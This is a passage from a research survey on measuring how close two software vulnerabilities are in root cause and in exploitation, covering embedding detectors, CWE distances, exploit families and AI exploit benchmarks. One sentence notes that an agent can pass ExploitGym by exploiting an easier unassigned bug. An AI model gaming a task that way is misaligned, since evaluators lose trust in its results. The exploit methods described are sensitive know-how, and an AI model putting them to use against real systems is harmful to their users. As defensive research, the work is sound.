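Many detectors from 2025 and 2026 use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text or code, with the aim that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Tools usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

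*VulCoCo* embeds known vulnerable functions and retrieves functions from other projects whose similarity scores are above a cut-off. It discards any candidate that is closer to the repaired version of the known function than to the vulnerable one. A language model then compares each remaining candidate with both versions to determine whether it has the same vulnerability.

In a test on ten real projects, this method found 127 vulnerable clones, whereas none of the older tools found more than 18. Its recall of 100% doesn't account for clones that every tool missed, because the researchers counted as real only those that at least one tool had found. Just over half of its reports were correct. The method clearly finds copies that fingerprints miss. In one case it matched a memory flaw in the `file` program to a copy in radare2, a reverse-engineering tool, after older detectors had missed the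 copy because of small changes in names and layout.

Embeddings, like token counts, change little when a bug is repaired. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions using CodeBERT, a model trained on code, and found an average similarity of 0.9988. The paper treats such stable, high scores as an advantage of cosine similarity, but they are a drawback for measuring the distance between bugs, because removing the bug lowered the average score by only about 0.001.

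*ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested newer embedding models on 938 search queries, each with a correct piece of code and at least one version containing a deliberately introduced bug. A buggy version scored higher than the correct one for 66.8% of queries with Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These percentages may exaggerate the problem, because a query can have several buggy versions and only one has to score higher than the correct code. The median gap between the correct and buggy versions' scores is more informative, and it was only 0.002 for both models.

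The difficulty also arises in compiled code. *Lares* (2025) describes a patch to the encryption library OpenSSL so small that tools comparing compiled programs struggle to distinguish the patched and unpatched versions.

This might happen because, according to *GraftyVul* (2026), the similarity scores of learned code embeddings depend much more on the samples' syntax and programming language than on the underlying vulnerability. The scores get worse when the language or setting changes, which is when a measure of root-cause distance would be most useful.

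A language model that reads both functions can do better, but its verdict is a judgment rather than a measurement. *VulCoCo*'s model wrongly flagged 15 repaired functions on its benchmark, all from cases where the original fix changed only a line or two. On a real project, it matched two image-processing functions and pointed to risky array accesses, although the original bug was a wrong data type. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, 2025) reports that even the best models then available struggled to distinguish vulnerable from patched code, though today's models may well be better.

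### Why a score needs its own scale

Similarity scores from different embedding models are not comparable. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) measured the scores that models gave to pairs of search queries and pieces of code, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. On one dataset, Nomic-embed-code gave correct matches an average of 42 and irrelevant code an average of 2. Voyage-code-3 gave them averages of 71 and 38. A score of 40 would therefore suggest a match if it came from Nomic-embed-code, but irrelevant code if it came from Voyage-code-3.

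Cut-offs can also depend on factors other than similarity. *VulCoCo* used 0.7 on its benchmark but 0.85 on real projects, mainly because a lower cut-off would have sent too many candidates to the language model and cost too much. Tracer's main cut-off was also 0.85, but it applied to counts of operations, so the two cut-offs are not comparable.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul offer the best evidence on whether a cut-off that works for one collection of code works for another. With one embedding model, the best cut-offs for six carefully built datasets ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. A cut-off of 0.19, the best for a different dataset, worked well on three of the six. On two others, it reduced agreement with the correct labels from nearly perfect to about a third, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cut-off of 0.5 worked well on all six. Cut-offs therefore carry over unevenly between these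 datasets, but the datasets test whether programs do the same task, so the results leave open how well cut-offs would carry over for bugs.

### Doubtful labels for Type-4 clones

A model trained on pairs of functions labelled as Type-4 clones might solve these problems. For years the standard collection was BigCloneBench, which contains more than eight million pairs of Java functions labelled as true clones. About 95% of them are in its loosest category, where Type-3 and Type-4 overlap.

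Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul argue that most labels in this category are wrong for the purpose. The dataset's judges looked at single functions and decided whether each performed a named task, such as copying a file, even as a minor part of its work. Software then paired all the approved functions with each other. For file copying, 3,090 functions produced nearly 4.8 million "clones", and nobody checked the pairs.

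The two researchers read 406 pairs and estimated that 93.9% of the category was mislabelled. They counted two functions as similar only if both had the same main purpose, and a looser definition would give a lower figure. But the estimate is still 84.4% if every pair they initially disagreed about counts as a true clone, and some labels would be wrong under any definition. For example, two functions labelled as transposing a matrix calculated distances between points and generated a random graph.

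Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the bad labels in BigCloneBench could affect results in 128 of 179 papers that used the dataset. They also cite an experiment in which a simple model scored well on it just by matching the names of variables and functions. A high score on BigCloneBench is therefore weak evidence that a tool can recognise the same behaviour in different code, and even weaker evidence that it can recognise the same mistake.

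The criticism does not apply to Types 1 to 3 or to newer tests with other labels, though the newer tests can have other problems. *VulCoCo* checked by hand only 100 of the 1,000 artificial clones in its benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the clones of Types 2 to 4 and also judged them in the main results, which may have made the task easier for it.

### How AFuzz compares hypotheses and seeds

AFuzz, Park and Yun's bug-hunting system that starts from historical bugs, has two mechanisms that come closer to comparing root causes. The first is an overlap check. When an agent proposes a place to look and a reason to expect a bug there, the system looks for earlier proposals in the same file and within 20 lines. If it finds none, it approves the new proposal. Otherwise, a small language model compares the hypotheses and rejects the new one if it repeats an old one.

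In Park and Yun's example, AFuzz had already found that part of V8's compiler stored a count in a field too small for it. An agent then proposed overflowing the same field through the compiler's handling of exceptions. The check rejected the proposal because the mistake was the same and only the route to it was new. The check ignores the trigger path and compares root causes, but only for proposals that are close in location. The same mistake in another file always passes. That suits a system looking for variants, but passing the check is therefore not evidence of a different root cause.

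AFuzz uses the second method to choose its next seeds. An agent analyzes each historical bug's root cause and how the bug works, and an embedding model turns the written analysis into a list of numbers. Because the model embeds a description of the bug, two bugs can be close together even if their code looks nothing alike. AFuzz then repeatedly picks the seed that adds the most variety to those already used.

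It measures variety by the determinant of a table of similarities. If these are cosine similarities, the determinant for two seeds with similarity c is 1 − c². Two seeds with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.19, and two with 0.5 would score 0.75, so the second pair would be the better choice.

Park and Yun compared this method with taking the newest seeds first and with choosing seeds at random. They ran each method once with a budget of about $1,000 and once on 100 seeds.

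| Choice of seeds | Proposals that passed, fixed budget | Bugs found | Proposals that passed, 100 seeds | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 99.0% | 2 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Newest first | 83.2% | 1 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Random | 90.2% | 2 | 90.7% | 6 |

Diverse seeds led to less repeated work. The newest seeds probably did worst because bugs reported around the same time often come from the same fuzzing campaign or code review and have similar causes. Diversity did not lead to more bugs being found, and random selection found the most in the 100-seed test, though Park and Yun consider the numbers too small to be conclusive.

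The pass rates are some evidence that the embeddings capture real differences between seeds, since seeds that were far apart led to fewer overlapping proposals. But Park and Yun built both devices to save effort, and their experiments do not validate either one as a measure of distance. The pass rate depends on what the small model classifies as a repeat, and none of the paper's five research questions is about whether a person who read two bugs would agree with the distance computed between them.

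Embedding a description also makes the distance depend on who wrote the description. The V8 bug above could be described as a count stored in too few bits, or as a safety check for oversized counts that V8 included in test versions but left out of the released version. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first would presumably put the bug near other integer errors and the second near other missing checks. Anyone who reports such a distance would need to use the same writer, instructions and embedding model for every bug, and even then a consistent bias in the descriptions would affect the distances.

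## Can weakness categories measure how similar two root causes are?

Weakness categories measure the similarity of two root causes only roughly, because the result depends on which part of each bug the label describes. They have an advantage over free descriptions, which vary with the writer, because everyone chooses from the same list, usually MITRE's CWE catalogue. The catalogue is a hierarchy, so two different labels can be close together or far apart.

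### The levels of the hierarchy

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes four levels of weakness, each more specific than the last. A pillar, such as Incorrect Calculation, is the most abstract. Classes come next, followed by base weaknesses, which have enough detail to suggest ways of detecting or preventing the mistake, and variants, which usually involve a particular language or technology. Uncontrolled Resource Consumption is a class because it could apply to any resource, whereas a base weakness might also name the resource.

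A base label is usually the best choice for a root cause, according to *CWE-197*, MITRE's entry for numeric truncation. In *CWE-682*, the entry for the pillar Incorrect Calculation, MITRE discourages using that label for real bugs.

### Two formulas for distance

The simplest distance is the number of steps from one label to the other through the nearest category that contains both. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, use this formula to grade AI models:

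distance(a, b) = up(a, LCA) + down(LCA, b)

LCA stands for lowest common ancestor, the nearest category that includes both labels. The formula adds the steps up from a to the LCA and the steps down from there to b. Identical labels are 0 apart, a label and its parent are 1 apart, and two children of the same parent are 2 apart. When an entry has several parents, the shortest path counts.

Counting steps treats them all as equal, although MITRE has divided some pillars much more finely than others. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE 1000*, a community guide to an earlier release, gives a maximum depth of six levels overall but only four under Incorrect Calculation. A step there may therefore represent a larger difference between weaknesses than a step elsewhere.

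Another formula gives more weight to rare categories. Let p(c) be the share of all labelled bugs that belong to category c or to anything below it. Then

rarity(c) = −log₂ p(c)

distance(a, b) = rarity(a) + rarity(b) − 2 × rarity(LCA)

A category's rarity is 0 if it contains every bug, and rises by 1 each time its share of bugs halves. Jiang–Conrath distance, which linguists use to compare the meanings of words, adds up the differences in rarity along the path between two categories. A step between a category and its parent therefore adds little distance when the category contains most of the parent's bugs. If it contains 90% of them, the step adds only 0.15.

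Both formulas give a distance of zero for any two bugs with the same label, however common the label is. If a shared rare label should count for more than a shared common one, the rarity of the LCA can serve as a separate measure of similarity.

### Measuring the FreeType bugs

Both FreeType bugs write past the end of a block on the heap, the memory a program reserves as it runs. Labeling them by this damage would make both CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow, and the distance between them zero. But Stone traces the 2014 bug to an integer overflow and the 2020 bug to a truncation, so labeling them by the failed operation would make them CWE-190 and CWE-197, respectively.

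These two labels are under different pillars in CWE 5.0, the current release. Integer overflow is directly below the pillar Incorrect Calculation, according to MITRE's *CWE-190*. Numeric truncation is three steps below its pillar. Its parent is Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types, which MITRE's *CWE-681* places under a class for type conversion. That class is under the pillar for improper control of a resource through its lifetime.

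The truncation path is from version 4.19.1. MITRE's list of changes between versions 4.20 and 5.0 shows that the relationships of truncation and the two categories above it changed, but not how. The list shows no relationship change for Incorrect Calculation, so none of the three moved directly under that pillar in 5.0.

Pillars have no common ancestor, so the formula needs an artificial root above them all. On the older path for truncation, the route goes four steps up to this root and two down to integer overflow, for a distance of 6. Truncation is two steps deeper than integer overflow even though both are base weaknesses, so part of the distance comes from how finely MITRE has divided each pillar.

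GCVE, a public vulnerability database, counts 4,667 vulnerabilities on its *Integer Overflow or Wraparound* page and 151 on its *Numeric Truncation Error* page. If the database had 300,000 labelled vulnerabilities in total, a round number for illustration, the rarity formula would give about 6.0 for integer overflow and 11.0 for truncation. The root's rarity is zero, so the bugs would be 17.0 apart. If truncation were as common as integer overflow, they would be only 12.0 apart.

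But rarity partly reflects how people label bugs. MITRE notes that truncation has traditionally been under-studied and under-reported. If researchers labelled more truncation bugs correctly, the distance would shrink even though the code had not changed.

The result also depends on which CWE view, or arrangement of entries, someone uses. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* describes a deliberately incomplete two-level view for vulnerability databases. That view and another for software developers both omit truncation, so anyone using either would have to substitute its parent, numeric conversion.

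| View | Path between the labels | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hierarchy | Truncation, numeric conversion, type conversion, resource lifetime, root, calculation, integer overflow | 6 |
| Simplified view for databases | Numeric conversion, type conversion, root, calculation, integer overflow | 4 |
| Software development | Numeric conversion, numeric errors, integer overflow | 2 |

Even within the complete hierarchy, the distance depends on which links count. MITRE records that a faulty numeric conversion "can precede" an incorrect calculation, which is roughly what happened in the 2020 bug. If that link counts as a step, it creates a shortcut between the two pillars and reduces the distance from 6 to 3.

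CWE 5.0 may eventually let a comparison show how two labels differ as well as how many steps apart they are. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the release of 28 October 2026 lets each relationship specify how its two entries differ, for example that one concerns a more specific kind of resource. But MITRE also made major changes to 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries, so a paper that reports a distance should state which release it used, even if many of those changes didn't affect the hierarchy.

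### Which part of the bug should the label describe?

A bug often involves several weaknesses in sequence. MITRE calls this a chain, in which a primary weakness is the root cause and resultant weaknesses follow from it. In one of the real bugs MITRE lists under truncation, as in the 2020 FreeType bug, a truncated number made a block of memory too small, and the program then wrote past the end of it.

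A single label can describe only one link in the chain. For the FreeType bugs, four choices are reasonable:

| What the label describes | 2014 bug | 2020 bug | Distance in the complete hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure to reject oversized images | CWE-1284 | CWE-1284 | 0 |
| The operation that went wrong | CWE-190 | CWE-197 | 6 |
| The wrong size for the block | CWE-131 | CWE-131 | 0 |
| The damage | CWE-122 | CWE-122 | 0 |

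Labelling bugs by cause therefore doesn't guarantee a nonzero distance. The distance between the bugs is 0 if the root cause is the failure to reject oversized images, as Stone holds, and 6 if it is the faulty arithmetic.

The choice of link can also change which of two bugs is closer to a third. MITRE describes a bug in a font library with four links: the program incorrectly converted a signed number to an unsigned one, the result wrapped around, the program reserved too small a block of memory, and it then wrote outside that block. If the label describes the conversion, this bug is two steps from the 2020 FreeType bug, because their labels have the same parent, and six steps from the 2014 bug. If the label describes the wraparound, this bug is zero steps from the 2014 bug and six from the 2020 one. The conversion better fits MITRE's definition of a primary weakness, but the wraparound is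 also a cause of the damage.

Published labels often describe the damage rather than the mistake that caused it. Nicholas Carlini used Anthropic's Claude to find CVE-2026-4747, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. FreeBSD's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) explains that the code copies part of a packet into a buffer without checking that the buffer is large enough. CWE has an entry for this mistake, CWE-120, Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input, but the CVE record's only label is CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow. By that label, the bug is at distance zero from every other bug labeled CWE-121, including those where the program checked the size but had calculated it wrongly.

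A label that does describe the cause can still be too broad. MITRE's examples of integer overflow include a tank gauge whose authentication fails when its clock overflows in 2038, and an image with dimensions so large that a calculation overflows. Both have the same label, so the distance between them is zero. GCVE's database has 4,667 vulnerabilities under that label, which form nearly 10.9 million pairs at distance zero. Many of those pairs probably have little in common beyond a number that got too large. A distance of zero is therefore weak evidence that a seed would have helped anyone find the second bug.

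### Using CWE distance to grade AI models

Recent research mostly uses CWE similarity to grade AI models. A model reads vulnerable code and names the weakness, and the researchers compare its answer with an accepted label for the same code. Each comparison involves only one bug, so it doesn't test whether two bugs with nearby labels have similar root causes. But the researchers still had to decide which wrong answers are nearly right, and their grading schemes differ on this.

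*From SFT to RL* (2026), which studies how to train models to detect vulnerabilities, has one of the stricter rules. It accepts only the correct label or its direct parent, and uses the same rule to reward models during training. If the correct label is use-after-free, meaning that a program uses memory it has already released, a model also gets credit for the parent category, Expired Pointer Dereference. It gets no credit for naming only a broader category, such as the pillar, since otherwise it could earn rewards by always giving a vague answer.

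*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) instead treats stack overflows, heap overflows and out-of-bounds writes as equivalent. This is a reasonable way to give partial credit to a model that has identified the damage, but it would be a poor way to compare root causes, because many different mistakes can lead to any of the three.

A third scheme accounts for the direction of the error. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) multiplies the path length by 2.0 if the answer is too general, by 1.8 if it is on a different branch, and by a smaller number, no lower than 1.1, if it is too specific. A model that answers "numeric conversion" when the correct label is truncation gets a penalty of 2.0, while the reverse mistake gets less than 1.8. That makes sense for grading, since a vague answer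 loses information. But when we compare two bugs, neither label is the correct one, and most people would expect the distance from the seed to the found bug to equal the distance back.

Zibaeirad and Vieira report the path length separately from the difference in depth between the answer and the correct label. They tested eight off-the-shelf models and 15 fine-tuned ones on vulnerable and patched versions of code from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. When asked to name the weakness, the models' first choice was exactly right less than 1.3% of the time. The fine-tuned models had only 4 to 32 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems.

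The dataset is more useful for showing how little a shared pillar means. Of the 103 vulnerabilities from 2025, 62 belong to the pillar for improper control of a resource through its lifetime, and any two of the 103 picked at random have about a 40% chance of sharing a pillar. A program that always named the most common pillar would be right 60% of the time without reading any code. Zibaeirad and Vieira report a score that gives each pillar equal weight, under which the same program would get only 20%, because the 2025 vulnerabilities fall under five pillars.

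Their leading example, CVE-2024-41010, also shows how a damage label can cause a good answer to be marked wrong. The kernel used a yes-or-no value where it needed to count an object's users, so it could release the object too early. The accepted label is use-after-free. CWE also has an entry for mistakes in updating such counts, which arguably describes the error better, but a model that chose it would fail an exact match.

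Path lengths need a comparison with chance for a similar reason. *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) sorted models' wrong answers by their distance from the correct label, expecting most to be near misses. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old models, distance had no meaningful relationship to the number of errors. The paper notes that more pairs of categories in its set are three or four steps apart than one or two. Random answers would therefore tend to be three or four steps off, so an average distance of three might show no understanding.

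*Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) avoids the hierarchy by using embeddings to compare the text of a model's answer with CWE's official description of the correct category. A model can get credit for a good explanation even if it gives the wrong CWE number. Like other embedding scores, this one has no fixed scale, and it still depends on whether the correct category describes the mistake or the damage.

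### Comparing bugs link by link

A full chain keeps the information that a single label leaves out. The Bugs Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a vulnerability as a chain of links, each with a cause, an operation and a consequence. The first cause is normally a mistake in code or design. Each link's consequence becomes the cause of the next, until the last link produces an error that an attacker can exploit.

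NIST designed the framework to describe vulnerabilities, not to measure distances, but two series can be lined up by operation. In plain words rather than NIST's own terms, the FreeType bugs look like this:

| Operation | 2014 bug | 2020 bug |
|---|---|---|
| Check the image's dimensions | No check, so oversized values get through | Check comes too late, so oversized values get through |
| Copy the dimensions into smaller variables | Plays no part | Shortens the values |
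| Calculate the size of the block | Result overflows and is too small | Correct arithmetic on shortened values gives too small a result |
| Reserve the block | Block is too small | Block is too small |
| Copy the image into the block | Writes past the end | Writes past the end |

All the differences come before the last two links. The table also separates a missing check from a late one. CWE-1284 (Improper Validation of Specified Quantity in Input) does not, because MITRE uses "improper" for both missing and incorrect behaviour.

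The comparison can also produce a number, for example by counting the links to add, remove or replace to turn one series into the other. If two links match only when both cause and consequence are the same, the FreeType bugs are 3 apart, with one link to add and two to replace. If only the consequence has to match, they are 1 apart. The number still depends on the matching rule, but a reader can see that rule and disagree with it, whereas a distance of 0 or 6 between two CWE labels does not show where the bugs differ.

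An analyst still has to decide where a series begins and how finely to divide it. One analyst might treat reserving the block and writing to it as a single link, leaving one match instead of two. Shared links near the end also tend to make bugs look more alike than their causes are, because many heap overflows involve a block that is too small and a write past its end. A measure of root-cause distance should therefore give most of the weight to the links before the damage.

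## Does a similar root cause mean a similar exploit?

A similar root cause often makes an old exploit easier to adapt, but not always. Sometimes almost the same attack works on two bugs with unrelated causes. An attack depends on both the root cause and what the attacker can do once the program goes wrong. Exploitation distance, or how much of an attack on one bug must change before it works on another, therefore needs its own measure.

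### The parts of exploitation distance

To compare two attacks, an analyst can look at four parts:

- **Access** is what the attacker needs in order to reach the bug, such as an account on the machine or a victim who opens a web page.
- **Control** is what the bug lets the attacker do, such as write four bytes to a chosen place in memory.
- **Technique** is the method that turns this limited control into the attacker's goal.
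- **Defences** are the obstacles on the way, such as a sandbox, which restricts a program even after an attacker has taken it over.

Azad's (2020) survey of public iPhone exploits gives more precise terms for control and technique. An exploit primitive is a fairly generic capability, such as reading any address in memory. An exploit strategy is the bug-specific method that produces the first useful primitive. An exploit technique is a reusable method for turning one primitive into another, usually a better one. A new bug normally needs a new strategy, but the techniques may carry over. Azad says the boundary between the bug-specific and generic parts is subjective, so two analysts could disagree about how much of an exploit needs replacing.

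Azad's survey includes two exploits for the same bug, CVE-2017-2370, in the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the iPhone. Both write past the end of a block of memory, but one corrupts the recorded size of a message while the other, Yalu102, plants a pointer to a forged object. Yalu102 has more in common with an unfinished exploit for CVE-2018-4150, which has a different root cause, than with the other exploit for its own bug. Yalu102 and the unfinished exploit both plant a pointer to a forged object and then follow the same steps to locate the kernel in memory, and the same defence blocks them.

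Exploitation distance depends on which exploit the attacker starts with. If a seed has several exploits, the sensible choice is the one that needs the least change. The distance can also differ by direction. An exploit that already gets past a defence will probably work where that defence is missing, but adapting an exploit to get past a new defence may take a lot of work.

### Four Internet Explorer bugs and one exploit method

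Both distances are small in a family of bugs in JScript, Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. JScript's garbage collector frees the memory of variables that a script no longer uses. In each bug, the collector failed to track a variable, so a script could keep using it after the engine had freed its memory.

*CVE-2019-1367* (Stone, Fratric and Lecigne, 2020) traces the family back to January 2018, when a Project Zero researcher found several such bugs with a fuzzer. Project Zero published the fuzzer, but it could not have found the first bug attackers used, because that bug involved features the fuzzer didn't support.

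| Bug | Date | Variable that the collector missed | What the script was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | Attack found December 2018 | The object that a function was working on | Checking an object's prototype |
| CVE-2019-1367 | Attack found September 2019 | The array of a function's arguments | Sorting a list |
| CVE-2019-1429 | Patched November 2019 | The same array | Sorting a list, or converting an object to text |
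| CVE-2020-0674 | Attack found January 2020 | The same arguments, referred to by name | Sorting a list |

The attackers used one exploit method throughout. They filled the freed memory with data they controlled, which let them forge JScript variables. They then used a forged object to read and write the browser's memory. To escape the browser's sandbox, they ran the same exploit inside a privileged Windows service. Much of this was already public. Project Zero had shown how to fill the freed memory in one of its 2018 bug reports, and other researchers had described the sandbox escape.

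Stone describes the result as "plug and play" because the attackers could put a new bug at the front of the exploit and keep the rest. The triggers that Project Zero wrote for the last three bugs differ by only a few lines.

Access varied more than the other parts. *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (Gidwani, 2020) reports that the attackers delivered the CVE-2019-1367 exploit through an Office document, which was unusual. They also used CVE-2020-0674 to escape Firefox's sandbox after breaking into the browser through a different bug.

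Google attributes all four exploits to the same actor. Gidwani reports that most of the targets Google observed were from North Korea or worked on issues related to it. Stone (2020) notes in *CVE-2020-0674* that the security company Qihoo 360 linked the attacks that combined CVE-2020-0674 with the Firefox bug to a group called Dark Hotel.

The family is good evidence that an exploit can carry over between near variants, but it is weaker evidence than four independent cases would be. Stone (2020) notes in a review of 2019's zero-days that one of the "new" exploits was for an old bug, CVE-2019-1367, which its first patch had failed to fix. The attackers also had a working exploit to start from, whereas someone who had seen only the patches would have needed to build one. Nobody has published how long each exploit took, so Stone is inferring that reuse saved work, although the inference is very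 plausible.

The same mistake appeared again in April 2020 as CVE-2020-0968. Microsoft first listed the bug as exploited but withdrew that claim a day later, so no confirmed attack shows whether the same exploit method would have worked again.

### When the two distances disagree

The table sorts pairs of bugs by both distances.

| | Exploitation near | Exploitation far |
|---|---|---|
| **Root cause near** | CVE-2019-1367 and CVE-2020-0674 in JScript (documented) | Dirty COW and its 2017 variant (difference in control documented, "far" inferred) |
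| **Root cause far** | Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail in Linux (documented by Copy Fail's finders) | CVE-2019-1367 and Copy Fail (inferred) |

Dirty COW was a Linux bug that let ordinary users write to files they only had permission to read. Bindecy's *CVE-2017-1000405* (2017) describes a variant that the patch didn't prevent. Before allowing a write, the patched kernel checked a marker on the block of memory to confirm that it had made a private copy, but another function could set that marker without any copying.

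An attacker could therefore write to read-only memory again, but only to unusually large blocks. These cannot hold regular files, so an exploit that relied on overwriting a system file would not have worked. Bindecy crashed several programs and thought some privileged ones might be exploitable. "Far" is an inference because Bindecy did not publish a full takeover to compare with the original.

Early estimates of exploitation distance can also be wrong. In December 2021, Apache released an incomplete fix for a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. The remaining flaw, CVE-2021-45046, affected only certain non-default configurations. The first advisory, which Jeff (2021) quotes in a mailing-list question, rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021) lists 9.0. Both scores are based on the same attack complexity and on an attack that needs no account or help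 from a victim. They differ on the damage, which rose from a limited loss of service to a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Severity is not the same as exploitation distance, but anyone who had used the first score to judge whether the old attack would carry over would probably have overestimated the distance.

The Linux bugs Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail have different causes but similar exploits. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* says that both let an ordinary user corrupt the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents. With either bug, the attacker alters the cached copy of a program that runs with full privileges and then runs it. Dirty Pipe came from mishandled flags on a data channel, whereas Copy Fail came from encryption code that writes four bytes past the end of its proper output.

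Several similar bugs followed in 2026. *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes five, including Copy Fail, and says they all come from kernel code that changes data in place without checking whether it belongs to a shared file page. Described this broadly, their root causes are close too. One of the five, PinTheft, fits that description less well, because in Rice's own account the kernel loses track of who owns a page and the attacker writes to it through an outdated pointer.

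PinTheft also shows that two bugs can be close on one part of exploitation distance and far apart on another. Its published exploit overwrites the same kind of target as Copy Fail's, so the techniques are similar. But it needs a kernel module that, among common Linux distributions, only Arch Linux includes by default, whereas Copy Fail affected essentially every mainstream distribution. A defender who doesn't run Arch would care more about this difference in access than about the shared technique.

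The far/far cell has no documented comparison. Project Zero's stated aim is to make attackers "start from scratch", with a new bug, unfamiliar code and a new exploitation method. The JScript and Copy Fail pair seems to belong in this cell, since one bug is in a browser's memory management and the other in a kernel's encryption code, and their exploits share no obvious steps. Most pairs of bugs picked at random probably belong here too.

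### How much work does a known bug save?

One way to put a number on exploitation distance is to compare costs:

exploitation distance = cost of attacking the found bug with the seed's exploit / cost without it

The result is 0 if the old exploit works unchanged, 1 if it doesn't help, and more than 1 if it misleads the attacker.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) give a rough estimate for the case where the root-cause distance is zero. They had an AI agent build exploits for 17 known Linux bugs on Android, then adapt each exploit to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. All 34 adaptations worked.

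| Task | Median cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| First exploit | $321 | $382 |
| Adapting it to a newer version of the same branch | $12 | $65 |
| Adapting it to a neighbouring branch | $33 | $183 |

The distance to a neighbouring branch is about 0.10 using medians but 0.48 using means, because a few adaptations were expensive. On the same branch, the agent mostly had to update fixed values such as addresses. On neighbouring branches, it often had to replace parts of the exploit that relied on something the other kernel lacked. These ratios are approximate because Shehada and Qian measured the cost of a first exploit only on the original kernel.

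Old exploits carried over less easily in *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Python web software. The researchers confirmed that 149 older versions not listed in the vulnerability databases had the same flaws as listed ones. The original proof of concept worked on only 22 of them, and the other 127 needed an adapted one.

In one case, an input that made a function in the Django web framework extremely slow had no effect on an older version, which lacked the branch of code that the input targeted. A different input made the same function just as slow through another branch. The best of 18 combinations of AI model and agent software adapted 58.3% of the 127 proofs, but no combination adapted more than 37.9% of those that needed a new path to the bug.

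Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also ran one agent without the original proof of concept or the description of its software environment. The agent's success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. This is fairly direct evidence that a worked example helps, though the test doesn't show how much each removal contributed to the drop.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, Anthropic, June 2026) starts from a patch instead of an exploit. An N-day is a publicly known bug that some users haven't yet patched. For Firefox's JavaScript engine, the models received the source code changes, the component's name, a severity rating, and builds from before and after the fix, but not the original reporter's test case. For the Windows kernel, they had no source code, only the compiled programs from before and after the patch, a reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public advisory.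 Each model had three attempts to trigger a crash for each bug.

| Result | Firefox's engine, 18 bugs | Windows kernel, 21 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that Claude Mythos Preview could crash | 14 | 18 |
| Bugs that Mythos Preview could fully exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 could crash | 11 | 15 |
| Bugs that Opus 4.8 could fully exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, the 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 each, while the eight exploits cost about $2,000 each on average. Learning where the mistake was and how to trigger it was a small part of the cost, even for the bugs the model could exploit.

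The study does not measure how much time the patches saved, because the models always had them. Xiao and colleagues mention that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after the relevant patch, and that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities in a 2020 analysis took at least a month to exploit. But those cases involved different bugs and human attackers, who may have had other reasons to wait.

The study also did not test whether a model given an exploit for one bug could adapt it to a variant. In the Firefox tests, an attempt counted only if it worked on the old build and failed on the patched one. An exploit for a variant that the patch had missed would have worked on both, so the grader would have rejected it. The Windows grader likewise checked that each exploit used the assigned bug. These rules make sense for measuring N-day exploits, but they exclude the results that a study of variants would need to count.

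### Who needs which distance

Someone writing a patch mainly needs root-cause distance, because a comprehensive patch has to cover the variants too. When a fix for one JScript bug left the collector's other omissions in place, attackers could use another bug with their existing exploit. Stone recommends analysing exploit techniques as well, and notes that vendors routinely patch bugs but less often block the techniques. Blocking the JScript method would presumably have made every bug in the family harder to exploit.

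Defenders need exploitation distance to estimate how much effort an attack would take. Rice similarly argues that defenders should analyse the primitive underlying the page-cache bugs instead of the individual CVE record. The estimate also depends on the attacker. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows bugs in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview could trigger crashes with 13 of them and fully exploited at least one from the "unlikely" group.

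Someone evaluating an AI system needs separate measures of how far the root cause and the exploit are from those of the seed. A single combined score could rate a system that finds an unfamiliar kind of mistake and exploits it with a published technique the same as one that finds a close variant and invents a new technique. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows that models can be much better at triggering a bug than at exploiting it. It gave models 41 known V8 bugs with their patches and tracked 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's code. The eight public models, all from May 2026 or earlier, routinely caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 among them ran its own code, and on only one bug. Mythos Preview, which was not among the eight, did so on 18.

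The type of bug predicted how far the public models got, but mostly did not predict whether Mythos Preview succeeded. Two bugs that are far apart for one model may therefore be close for a stronger one, so any exploitation distance measured in effort should be reported with the model used.

An evaluator also has to check which bug the system exploited. *ExploitGym* (2026), another benchmark, uses an AI judge to check whether an exploit relies on the assigned bug, since an agent can succeed by finding an easier one. Without that check, the evaluator could measure the distance to the wrong bug.

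## From which known bug should the distance be measured?

An evaluator who knows which bug a system found still has to choose an earlier bug to compare it with. One choice is the designated seed, the bug that the people running the search gave the system. Another is the nearest known bug, the most similar one in some collection, whether or not anyone gave it to the system. The distances measured from these two bugs can be very different. If the prompt contained no bug, only the nearest known bug is available.

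### Two quantities

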